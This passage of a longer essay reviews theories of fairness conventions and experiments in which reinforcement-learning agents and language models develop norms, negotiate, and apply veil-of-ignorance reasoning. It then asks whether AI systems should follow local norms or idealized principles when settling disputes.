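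Street's direct target is theories that rest on moral facts independent of human reasoning, and Rawls's theory does not. She thinks that what is valuable depends on what people value, so she is not a general sceptic. But anyone who builds a theory on present convictions has to account for where those convictions came from. Rawls, for example, starts from the idea that citizens are free and equal, but Aristotle would have denied that barbarians and women are.

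The political philosopher Gerald Gaus insists that his account of a justified social morality does not need naturalistic foundations, since people can accept moral rules from many perspectives, including religious ones. Theories like his and Rawls's appeal to what people would accept under suitable conditions, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made can't bind anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the usual answer, that the imagined agreement is meant to show what reasons people have. This meets the objection, but the theory then depends on people having those reasons, and a landowner who does not care about justifying himself to his labourers can still ask why he should care.

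Neither a theory based on existing conventions nor one based on ideal principles has authority by default. People have a reason to follow an existing convention because others follow it, and no discovery about its origins can remove that reason. Drivers who learn that they drive on the left because of a historical accident should still drive on the left. But the same reason would have given a Greek slave-owner grounds only for doing what his neighbours expected of him. A defender of an ideal principle can condemn the slave-owner outright, but must then defend the principle against someone who rejects it.

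Hédoin prefers versions of conventionalism that emphasize people's reasons for having a convention. One way to develop this is to borrow Rawls's idea of publicity, that citizens should be able to know and accept the complete justification of their principles, including the beliefs about human nature and society behind them. The Yorkshire villagers could learn everything about the origins of their driftwood rule and happily keep it. Eve might feel differently about her index if she learned that it was a quarter of the landowner's because his grandfather had kept armed men. But if she had adapted as thoroughly as Qizilbash fears, she might learn this and still think 20 units was her fair share.

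## What have experiments with artificial agents shown about how norms arise and are enforced?

Researchers can watch artificial agents learn to live together, but they cannot go back and watch early humans acquire a sense of fairness. In Skyrms's simulations, players chose from a short list of possible demands and copied whoever did well. The agents in newer experiments have to learn much more, and some are language models that can already generate text about fairness. The results support Binmore's view that punishment can sustain almost any arrangement, but they give little support to his view that groups choose among these arrangements as if from behind a veil of ignorance.

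Several of these experiments use multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever brought higher rewards. In the multi-agent version, several agents learn at once in a shared world, often a small grid like an old video game, so what works for one depends on what the others have learned. They can usually punish one another, for example by firing a beam that lowers the target's reward. They begin by acting at random and have to learn even basic skills, such as walking up to a berry or aiming the beam. The results can depend heavily on the rewards the researchers choose.

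### Why would a group enforce a pointless rule?

By the folk theorem, the threat of punishment can keep people to an arrangement, but only if they believe that others will carry it out. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, suggested that apparently pointless rules help people check whether others will punish violations. They call a rule "silly" if breaking it has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare. In their example, men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, keep their arrows warm in smoke, use only dark feathers and make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mocked one man who made longer arrows with bright feathers.

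In the model's groups of 100 agents, some always punish rule-breakers and the rest never do. Agents estimate the share of punishers from what they see, rather than learning by trial and error, and leave the group for good if staying no longer seems worthwhile. In each interaction, one agent is the potential victim of a rule-breaker and another is a bystander. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing, but both agents still learn whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount each time they show that they are punishers.

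When agents were confident that 60 per cent of the group were punishers, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them collapsed more often. Silly rules could help when agents were much less sure of the share, although it was still 60 per cent. If the rules imposed little burden and governed nine interactions in ten, about three quarters of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share fell to 40 per cent, so that members did better to leave, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

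The difference comes from the amount of evidence. Suppose 60 per cent of a group are punishers. After ten interactions under important rules and none under silly ones, an agent that starts out unsure has about a 17 per cent chance of thinking punishers are a minority. If it has also had 90 interactions under silly rules, the chance is about 2 per cent.

This gives Binmore a partial answer to Seabright, who doubts that foragers could have watched one another closely enough. Foragers can see the feathers on everyone's arrows, even if they can't see who eats honey alone in the forest. The answer works only if those who punish silly offences also punish serious ones, which the model assumes by having each agent punish both or neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether people would be less sure that anyone was enforcing the important rules if many machines, such as self-driving cars,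 ignored the silly ones.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports another benefit of silly rules, this time with agents that do learn by trial and error. Eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 time steps after an agent eats a berry of that colour, its later berries are worth only 1 point each. The delay makes it very hard for agents to learn which berry caused the loss. Köster and colleagues trained 15 separate populations under each of two sets of taboos, and some others with no taboo.

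Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. In the next version, the other agents saw any agent that ate a poisonous berry change colour. Hitting a marked agent with the beam gave the shooter 15 points and took 35 from the target, while hitting an unmarked agent took 20 from the shooter. Agents first learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the poison, and the group earned more points in total, even after subtracting those lost through punishment.

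The last version added a taboo on a harmless berry. Groups with this taboo earned the most in the middle of training, even though it should have been a waste. The researchers divided training into ten stages, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them, or two after correcting for the ten comparisons.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. Chasing an offender and aiming the beam take the same skills whichever taboo the offender broke, so a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn them. To test this, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked player and better at avoiding the poisonous berry. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder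 to identify, though the pattern was uneven.

The experiment is good evidence that punishment can make self-interested learners obey an arbitrary taboo. It doesn't explain why anyone would punish, because the researchers gave agents nearly four berries' worth of points for each marked agent they hit. In Binmore's theory, punishers have to find punishment worthwhile without such a reward. The researchers also chose the taboos and had the program mark the offenders, so the experiment doesn't show how a group comes to forbid one thing rather than another.

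### Can a group settle on a norm that nobody wants?

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents develop the content of their norms. Each agent could see every punishment in the group and learned to predict what the others would punish. It received a small bonus for punishing such behaviour and a penalty for punishing anything else. Nothing was forbidden at the start, so any norm had to arise from the agents' own early behaviour.

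In one of their two games, sixteen agents grow red, green and blue berries. The more of the field a colour covers, the faster it grows, so the group does best if it plants only one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Every agent would also rather eat than plant. Like the Meeting Game, this game has several good outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best.

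Over 20 runs, groups with the norm-learning system were better at settling on one colour than groups of ordinary learners, and they earned more. Ten runs of the other game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave similar results. The improvement came from whom the norm-learning agents punished, since they did not punish less often than ordinary learners. In the berry game, they came to punish agents that planted the wrong colour or planted nothing.

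Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent prefers. If the agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and to punish those who planted nothing, they learned to treat planting blue as approved behaviour, and their punishments then kept the group planting it.

People behind a veil of ignorance would have avoided this. Suppose a berry is worth 2 to an agent that prefers its colour and 1 to any other agent. If the group could switch easily between red and green and spent half its time on each, every agent would average 1.5 per berry. If it stayed with blue, every agent would get 1. People who didn't know which colour they would prefer would therefore choose to alternate. But the agents could not reason this way because they could see punishments but not how much the others gained from each colour. The outcome fits Sugden's account of conventions better than Binmore's, because an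 early accident selected the norm and expectations kept it in place.

The bonus for punishing with the group is an important limitation because it gives agents a built-in preference for enforcing whatever the group enforces. This is closer to Gintis's strong reciprocity than to Binmore's self-interested players. The norms were also fragile. The researchers had to stop agents from updating their idea of what the group disapproved of after a certain point in training. When the updating continued in the pollution game, earnings rose quickly and then fell. The researchers suggest that this may be because once everyone obeys a norm, agents see no more punishments and forget what the norm was. If so, a few harmless offences might help to maintain a norm by giving agents punishments to observe.

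Agents can also learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer the rules from how others behave and follow them. Newcomers pick up existing norms quickly, and groups that start with none converge on shared ones. But these agents comply by design, so the experiment shows how people might learn what a rule requires but doesn't explain why they would obey it when doing so is against their interests.

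### Conventions among language models

A convention needs no punishment if everyone wants to do what the others do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether such conventions arise among language models. In groups of 24 copies of the same model, randomly paired copies each picked a name from the same ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its own last five meetings, and the researchers didn't tell it that it belonged to a larger group.

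Every model tested reached a group-wide convention, and three of the four did so within about fifteen rounds. Larger groups of up to 200 also reached consensus. Once a group had settled on a name, it kept using that name, as we would expect from Lewis's definition of a convention.

Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when individual models showed no preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in groups with only two names to choose from. In the case they examined most closely, an agent that matched its first partner almost always repeated the name, and one that failed almost always switched. By the third meeting, agents treated the two names differently. After one history of two failed matches, they picked one name 85 per cent of the time, but when the names in that history were swapped, they picked the other name only 45 per cent of the time. Over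 repeated meetings, this difference grew into a consensus on the favoured name.

The researchers then added agents that always used the losing name. Once this committed minority was large enough, the whole group switched to the minority's name. Overturning a favoured name took a larger minority. In earlier experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent of the group.

Similarly, in Young's model of bargaining, populations spend most of their time at location 7 in the Meeting Game because it takes the most mistakes to move them away from it. But location 7 is stable because of the players' payoffs, whereas all the names in Ashery and colleagues' experiment were worth the same. Their stability came from quirks of the language models, and different models favoured different names. Language models can therefore settle on a convention and maintain it even if it is neither fair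 nor close to the Nash bargain. The language models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well have different quirks.

No agent in this experiment had a stake in which name won, so we can learn little about fairness from it. If one name had rewarded some agents more than others, those agents would have had a reason to hold out for it.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, is about conflicts of this kind. Its simplest example is a repeated game in which two players, called Adam and Eve, choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

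| Outcome | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| They toss a coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

With equal social indices, a utilitarian chooses Bach, an egalitarian chooses Stravinsky, and the Nash bargaining solution is the coin toss. If one agent has learned to maximize the sum of payoffs and the other to avoid inequality, they can go to different concerts forever and earn nothing, although both are trying to cooperate.

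Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. The agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. In games like the one in the table, they did somewhat worse with a partner that had the same standard of fairness and much worse with one that had a different standard.

In a more complicated game, agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and a score of 1 meant that they had done as well as possible by at least one of the two standards. Pairs in which both agents maximized the sum scored 0.82, and pairs in which both disliked inequality scored 0.95. One mixed pairing scored only 0.12, partly because agents can mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating and punish it. The mixed pairing scored 0.92 when the roles were reversed. Disagreement about fairness can therefore do great harm or almost none, depending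 on which party holds which view.

The researchers also built flexible agents that accept either standard and switch when their partner seems to be following the other one. Two of these agents scored 0.91 together, but a flexible agent paired with one that accepts only one standard ends up following that standard. A company that sends an agent to negotiate therefore has a reason to give it only the standard that suits the company, and if both companies do this, both may lose.

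These results support Binmore's claim that fairness can coordinate people only if they share a standard. He expects people to develop one by imitating each other. In the concert game, imitation should raise Adam's index to twice Eve's, so that the coin toss gives both the same rescaled gain and becomes the fair outcome. But this process requires a long history of dealing with and copying one another, which agents trained by separate companies may not have.

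### Who has to insist on fairness?

The effect of players who never change their behaviour depends on their role. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, using a mathematical model of the ultimatum game. The model has 100 simulated human proposers, who offer either half the money or a tenth, and 100 simulated human receivers, who either insist on half or accept anything. These players tend to copy more successful players in the same role. The researchers then added AI agents that never changed their behaviour.

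AI proposers that always offered half did little to promote fairness when people nearly always copied whoever earned more. Receivers who would accept anything got the same half from them as those who insisted on it, so the AI proposers gave receivers no reason to insist, and human proposers could keep making low offers.

AI receivers that rejected low offers were much more effective. A low offer pays the proposer 0.9 if the receiver accepts it, while an offer of half always pays 0.5. Fair offers therefore earn more on average when more than four ninths of receivers reject low ones. In the model, which also includes random changes in behaviour, about 58 strict AI receivers were enough to bring both human groups to the fair outcome. Mixtures also worked, such as 20 strict receivers and 38 generous proposers.

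The most efficient agents were AI proposers that offered half to receivers who insisted on it and a tenth to everyone else. About eight were enough, because people then earned more by insisting on half. This result depends on the AI having advance information about what each person will accept. It was also less robust, with an almost completely fair population emerging in about half of the combinations of payoffs and other settings that Song and colleagues tried, compared with about 88 per cent for agents with fixed behaviour.

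The model is consistent with Binmore's claim that a fair division lasts when people expect others to reject an unfair one. It also makes rejection easy to explain, since an AI agent can refuse money without regret. But the researchers chose half as the fair share. If the strict receivers had demanded 70 per cent, proposers who met the demand would have kept 30 per cent, which is more than they would have earned from low offers once over two thirds of receivers were strict. That norm could therefore have lasted too, though it would have needed more strict receivers than an equal split.

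### Do language models reason from behind a veil?

None of these experiments produced anything like the original position, and in most it had little chance to appear because the agents could not compare their gains, had a welfare standard from the start, or had only two strategies. Language models can at least describe what it would be like to be someone else, so experiments with them might seem more promising.

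The way language models are trained makes evidence from them hard to interpret. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) cites a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues which found that fairness in language-model bargaining comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. That text contains human judgements about fairness and probably many discussions of Rawls, so a model that divides money equally may only be repeating what people have written. Comparing models with people, as *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) does, therefore cannot by itself show how either reached their judgements.

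Singh reports that Lewis and colleagues found that negotiating agents lost their tendency to reach balanced deals when further training rewarded them for their own results. Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi found that models behaved less fairly when instructed to maximize their reward, and more fairly when a third party enforced a norm. The loss of fairness under selfish incentives resembles Binmore's account of people who bring fairness into the laboratory as a habit and lose it as they learn which choices earn them more. But Chawla and colleagues found that selfish training does not always make outcomes less fair, so the decline may depend on how researchers train the agents.

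Other researchers supply the standard of fairness. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two agents negotiate over scarce resources. One can consult documents that set out an ethical framework, while the other either has no such documents or has a bias the researchers gave it. The experiment can show whether a principled negotiator influences a biased one, but any principle the pair end up following may come from the documents.

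A better test would use a problem where neither an equal split nor a familiar principle gives the answer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargain over supply contracts for which game theory predicts a particular outcome. The main part of the experiment has 2,160 negotiations among nine models, and the instructions give the rules but not the best strategy. Researchers can use the prediction to tell whether agents bargain as self-interested players would, but it would be harder to tell whether an agent that departs from it is being fair or has made a mistake.

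Researchers can also invent norms that no model has read about. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 such norms, including a rule that a contribution must be longer than 400 words. A model takes part in a community's debates and has to work out the rules from how the others behave, so if it follows a rule, it must have learned that rule during the debates.

A similar method could test Binmore's theory. Researchers could disguise the Meeting Game with invented roles and goods, keep each agent in one role, and let a group play until it settled on location 7. They could then double all of Eve's gains from meeting. Agents that still compared gains by their old indices, as if from behind a veil, would leave location 7, while agents that followed precedent or maximized the Nash product would stay.

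The fixed roles matter because selfish agents that took turns as Adam and Eve could learn to meet at location 8, which would look like reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with agents that learn from scratch, since a language model might recognize the disguised problem and reproduce what Rawls or Binmore would recommend.

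## Should an AI follow evolved fairness conventions or an ideal of justification?

Suppose Adam and Eve ask an AI system to decide where to meet. His social index is 3 and hers is 2 in their society, so location 7 is fair by the usual standard. He gains 30 there and she gains 20. A system that gave them equal indices would send them to location 6, where each gains 24.

Eve can complain about location 7 because the ratio of 3 to 2 reflects what people in her position could get by bargaining with people in Adam's, and an AI system with no stake in the outcome has no obvious reason to repeat it. If the system chooses location 6, Adam can complain that he loses 6 units that everybody, including Eve, had regarded as fairly his, and that nobody consulted him about whether a software company should reform the norm.

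Adam can also question whether location 6 treats the two of them alike, since their units of utility are arbitrary. If his utilities were all halved, equal gains would put the pair close to location 8, which suits him better than the convention does. A developer who wants to give people equal weight therefore first has to decide what to measure, such as money, time or need.

Either decision would be stable for the day, because both locations are equilibria. Keeping the pair at location 6 is harder, because Adam could stop using the system and bargain for location 7. If only Eve follows the advice, she waits at location 6 while Adam goes to location 7 out of habit, and neither gains anything.

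### Following the norms people already have

The case for following evolved conventions starts from the fact that people disagree about values and still live together. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to the idea that a society has a hidden shared goal for an AI system to discover and pursue. Their main example of this idea is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. They think this wrongly treats moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding. In their view, many disagreements will never go away, and societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, including courts, laws and a shared sense of what is appropriate.

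Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behaviour that people conventionally encourage among strangers by showing approval or disapproval. Appropriate behaviour varies with the setting. Two people with a cake might cut it in half, let one cut and the other choose, or give less to whoever is on a diet. On this view, an AI system should work out which practice applies. It should choose location 7 because Adam and Eve already accept it, and insisting on location 6 would start a quarrel that the norm had prevented.

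This is not simple obedience. Leibo and colleagues point out that every decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, and that a society has to keep the losers engaged. If many Eves were about to stop cooperating, location 7 would no longer prevent conflict. But an Eve who has learned to think she deserves 20 units will keep cooperating, so a test based on whether people cooperate would miss her.

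Leibo and colleagues also accept that appropriate behaviour can be bad. They cite research by Babcock and colleagues, who found that women volunteer for useful but unrewarding tasks more often than men do, and are asked to do them more often. An AI system that had learned an office's customs might give women most of these tasks and still count as acting appropriately. Leibo and colleagues point out that people can change a norm by acting together, but that leaves open what the system should do in the meantime.

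*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) leaves more room for criticism. It argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and not simply the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. A mediator, for example, has a stricter duty of impartiality than an ordinary citizen, so an AI mediator might have grounds to question Adam's index even if his neighbours never do.

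The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has a practical argument for attending to local norms. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that fixed documents such as constitutions are not enough, because a society's norms keep changing and AI systems have to adapt. She calls the ability to work out which norms a community enforces "normative competence".

Language models have so far had trouble learning a group's norms. In *Reading the Room*, Hadfield and her co-authors had a newcomer model answer difficult exam questions alongside two other models, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule. Even a frontier model rarely followed the rule when it could only look back over its last ten debates. Adding a component designed to look for norms helped considerably.

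The researchers then gave the other models personal quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these too, and the better they followed the real norm, the more quirks they copied. In a further test, the newcomers had to keep their answers under 200 words, though some quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, used up most of that limit. Most newcomers kept the quirks and got worse at both following the norm and answering the questions. Children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying leaves them worse off.

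Later models may well overcome this weakness, but an AI system could perfectly observe how people follow a norm and still not know what the norm requires in a new case. People might go to location 7 because of their indices, out of habit, or because it maximizes the Nash product. They all behave alike until something changes, as when Eve's gains doubled in the earlier example.

### Principles people would choose under fair conditions

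In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates the technical question of how to build values into AI systems from the question of which values to build in. He proposes using Rawls's veil of ignorance to choose general principles for AI, instead of judging case by case.

People in a diverse society don't share a moral theory, so a developer who builds her favourite one into an AI imposes it on everybody else. If she builds in the local convention instead, she may be imposing the interests of whoever was stronger when it formed. Principles that people chose without knowing how they would be affected avoid both problems, which is the best argument for using them. The public can also debate a principle more easily than thousands of separate rulings.

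Scanlon's version of contractualism doesn't require a veil of ignorance. According to Le Pargneux, it condemns an act if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Grounds for rejecting a principle include its effects on a person's well-being and its unfairness. Eve could object that location 7 is unfair, and Adam could object to the effect of location 6 on his well-being. An AI system could therefore use the test to identify what sort of reasons to weigh, but not to decide how to weigh them here.

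Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some much richer than others. The participant's own harvest determined their bonus of up to £1.50. The participant chose one of two rules for an AI assistant, which would either collect as many trees as possible by helping in the richest fields or help those with the poorest fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others found out afterwards. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

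The table compares the odds of choosing to help the worst off in the two conditions. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds behind the veil, compared with a known field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with written descriptions | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the first study | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested trees in a video game | 2.2 |
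| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | The rules were labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

The size of the effect is uncertain, especially in the first study, where the plausible range runs from 2.7 to 37.6. But most participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst off, which counts against Binmore's prediction that people will maximize the average if someone enforces the result. The assistant was certain to carry out the rule, and a participant with an equal chance of each field could expect more trees from the rule that collected the most. Caution about risk is unlikely to explain the choice, because so little money was at stake. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness accounted for 51 per cent. However, participants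 gave their reasons only after choosing.

Binmore could reply that people brought a habit from everyday life, where nobody enforces such deals, and had no time to unlearn it. The fourth study supports him a little, because participants behind the veil still favoured the worst off when they knew there was nobody else to be fair to.

Weidinger and colleagues then assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which rule they would want for a hypothetical next round. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept to that choice even though they would now do better under the other rule, compared with only 30 per cent of those who had made the same choice knowing their field. In both conditions, most participants who had chosen the largest total and then drew a poor field changed their minds. Only 29 per cent of those who had chosen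 behind the veil kept to their choice.

This resembles Binmore's test of whether anyone wants to reopen a deal after learning who they are. As he would expect, the utilitarian choice held up badly among those who lost by it. The egalitarian choice held up better than self-interest can explain, but mainly among people who had made it behind the veil. If an AI system simply imposed location 6 on Adam, he might therefore be much less loyal to it than if he had helped choose the rule without knowing his role.

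The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because a tree was worth the same to everyone and chance decided who had which field. In a real dispute, Adam might say that he had earned his field or that the AI assistant belonged to him. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing the effect of ownership. They also acknowledge that experiments can inform a moral debate but not settle it.

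### Approximating an ideal agreement

An AI system can seldom bring together everyone a decision affects, and working out what they would agree to takes time and computing power. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that the system treat an ideal agreement as its standard but usually approximate it with methods that use fewer resources. Having people actually negotiate uses the most. The system could instead simulate the negotiation, or consider what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way. It could also save effort by reusing earlier results, such as a rule or a fixed set of weights for people's welfare.

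For example, a town might ban noise after 10 p.m. because most people would agree to that on most nights. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an AI system that understands the purpose of the rule can allow an exception. Its advantage over a system that simply obeys norms is that it has a reason to follow the rule and can tell when that reason no longer applies.

In one formal version, Levine and colleagues measure the ideal by the Nash product for everyone affected. The system chooses the method for which

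expected product of gains − cost of the method

is highest. Suppose a quick rule of equal gains leads to location 6, where the product is 576, and a simulated negotiation leads to location 7, where it is 600. The simulation is worth running if it costs less than 24 more than the rule. But if we double all of Adam's numbers, the difference becomes 48. Nash's solution itself does not depend on the units, but the decision about how hard to look for it does, so the developer needs a common scale after all.

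Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving four language models different instructions. One set of cases involved dilemmas an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot reach. The usual rule gave the right answer in 120 easy cases, but in 120 hard ones everyone would benefit from breaking it. Models told to apply rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate bargaining were almost always right but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method first were usually right and used a moderate amount.

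However, Levine and colleagues themselves decided which answers were right, using the result of an imagined bargain for the hard cases. The experiment therefore shows that models can reason this way and save effort by doing so, but not that the people concerned would accept the answers.

The Meeting Game also shows that the methods that take less effort can give results that differ from the ideal's. The table shows where Adam and Eve would go under several methods, first in the original game and then after Eve's gains double.

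| Method | Original game | After Eve's gains double |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the Nash product | Location 7 | Location 7 |
| Follow precedent | Location 7 | Location 7 |
| Share gains by the old indices of 3 and 2 | Location 7 | Between locations 8 and 9 |
| Share gains equally | Location 6 | Between locations 7 and 8 |
| Give each unit equal weight and maximize the sum | Location 8 | Location 3 |

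Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default when simulating bargaining would take too much computation. In the original game, this default would leave Eve with a gain of only 16, less than she gets from either the convention or equal gains. After her gains double, it would leave Adam with only 12. To get near the Nash bargain by adding up weighted gains, the system would need weights based on Binmore's indices, which it could calculate only after finding the bargain.

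Moore and colleagues, who found that Americans preferred compromises with the largest Nash product, also checked how often the choice of method matters. The option with the largest sum differed from the one with the largest product in 17 per cent of their randomly generated problems, but in under 1 per cent of cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Even a small percentage can mean many decisions if an AI system makes millions of them. They also gave their problems to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Its answers favoured the product even more strongly than people's did, but on some sets of problems it did little better than chance at picking an option that was best by both rules.

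The proposal depends less on bargaining power than Binmore's theory does. Suppose Adam and Eve have 100 units to divide, and a child can neither help nor threaten them. If only the two adults bargain, each gets 50 and the child depends on their sympathy. If the AI system counts the child among those affected, maximizing the Nash product gives each of the three about 33. Levine and colleagues also exclude agreements that depend on coercion. In the earlier well example, Adam could not get more by threatening Eve's garden, but he could still benefit from having his own well. These results are attractive, but they come from moral decisions about who counts and which threats to ignore, not from the Nash product.

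Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, recommends the golden rule, veils of ignorance, and asking what policies one would want a wider class of agents to use in the same situation. It also asks Claude to behave in conventional, expected ways by default. This guidance is sensible for everyday cases, but it does not decide between Adam and Eve, since a veil of ignorance can lead to either location 6 or location 8. Asking about a wider class of agents may be the most useful of the three methods for an AI system, because thousands of copies may face the same choice, which makes any answer in effect a policy.

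### Would an AI enforcer favour the largest total?

An AI system that books the meeting place and fines anyone who fails to turn up has some of the powers of Binmore's philosopher-king. By Binmore's reasoning, people choosing behind a veil should pick location 8 if they know that the system will enforce their choice. A system that enforced equal gains instead would therefore leave each of them 2 units worse off on average.

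Binmore's result requires Adam and Eve to choose before they know their roles and then to be bound by the choice. Enforcement alone is not enough, because if they already know who they are and bargain as equals, an enforcer just holds them to location 7. This could happen in practice if people signed up to a service that settles thousands of small conflicts over parking spaces or meeting times, where each of them is sometimes Adam and sometimes Eve. They would have good reason to want the largest total. A tenant who will always be in Eve's position has no such reason when the same service sets her rent.

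It would therefore make sense to let the same AI system maximize the total for parking spaces but not for rents. But most participants in Weidinger and colleagues' study wanted to protect the worst off even when they themselves had an equal chance of every role, so a developer shouldn't assume that people want the largest total for parking either.

The company that runs an AI system has interests of its own, unlike the philosopher-king. If Adams pay for the premium version and Eves use the free one, the company will be tempted to find arguments for location 8. In Binmore's terms, the company is another player, and somebody has to give it a reason to enforce the rule people chose.

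### Whose indices would it use?

An AI system that follows local norms can use the local indices, unless Adam and Eve come from communities with different ones. Leibo and colleagues would like many different AI systems that communities can customize for themselves. This works well for humour or manners, but less well when two communities have to divide something, because their systems may clash as badly as the mismatched agents that Stastny and colleagues trained.

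One way to find a shared standard is to ask people systematically. Edelman and colleagues describe a method that Klingefjord and colleagues tested with a representative sample of Americans. A language model interviewed each participant about a difficult question, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviews went beyond slogans to identify participants' values, meaning what they thought an answer should take into account. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a map showing which values people considered wiser in each situation. Of the participants, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

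Researchers could apply a similar method to social indices by asking whether a society that moved from a 3-to-2 ratio to equal indices would have become wiser. Adams might be less generous than the participants in the original study, who gave up nothing by accepting the result. Eves who had adapted to a low index might also defend it. Still, asking people to compare standards and give reasons would at least show the developer whether they endorse the ratio or have never questioned it.

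### Acting on millions of people at once

Leibo and colleagues say that one person acting alone cannot change what is appropriate among strangers. An AI system that advises millions of people might be able to. Suppose that Adams and Eves all go to location 7, meet a new partner every day, and don't know whether a partner uses the system. If the system persuades 46 per cent of Adams to go to location 6, an Eve will gain slightly more on average by going there too. Once the Eves have moved, the other Adams have to follow. If the system advises only Eves, it needs to persuade about 56 per cent of them. It needs to persuade fewer Adams, but they have less reason to take the advice because they lose by the change.

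The system could also stop the norm from changing. If 60 per cent of each group always follow its advice to go to location 7, nobody else has a reason to join the remaining 40 per cent, even if they all go to location 6. A developer who tells the system to respect local norms is therefore still influencing them. If a system that learns norms by observation, as Hadfield proposes, became popular, much of the behaviour it observed would result from its own advice, and it could wrongly count this as independent support for the norms.

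A developer could reduce both effects by having the system explain the options without choosing between them. Adam and Eve would see what each of them gains at locations 6 and 7 and decide for themselves. This would give up some of the speed that makes fairness norms useful, so it suits decisions about leases and wages better than decisions about parking spaces.

### Changing the institutions as well

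Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems can do harm even when they do exactly what their operators want, because the operators' aims may conflict with everyone else's. They therefore want to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. In one of their proposals, AI intermediaries would negotiate contracts for thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much the consumers' lives had improved. A group of consumers that can take its business elsewhere has more influence over a large company than a single customer does.

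An intermediary of this kind changes the bargain. Suppose an institution gives Eve a better alternative if she and Adam fail to meet, so that her status quo payoff rises from 2 to 10. The Nash bargaining solution then moves from location 7 to location 6, where the product of their gains is 24 × 16 = 384, compared with 360 at location 7. Location 6 also fits the old indices, because Adam's gain of 24 and Eve's gain of 16 are in the ratio of 3 to 2. Eve now gets 26, and neither the convention nor Adam's bargaining power will return the pair to location 7.

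This makes location 6 easier to sustain than if an AI system had just announced it. But someone has to pay for Eve's better alternative, and an intermediary powerful enough to help thousands of Eves could also exploit them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical. They also want people to be able to inspect the values their systems use, which would make exploitation easier to detect.

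### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

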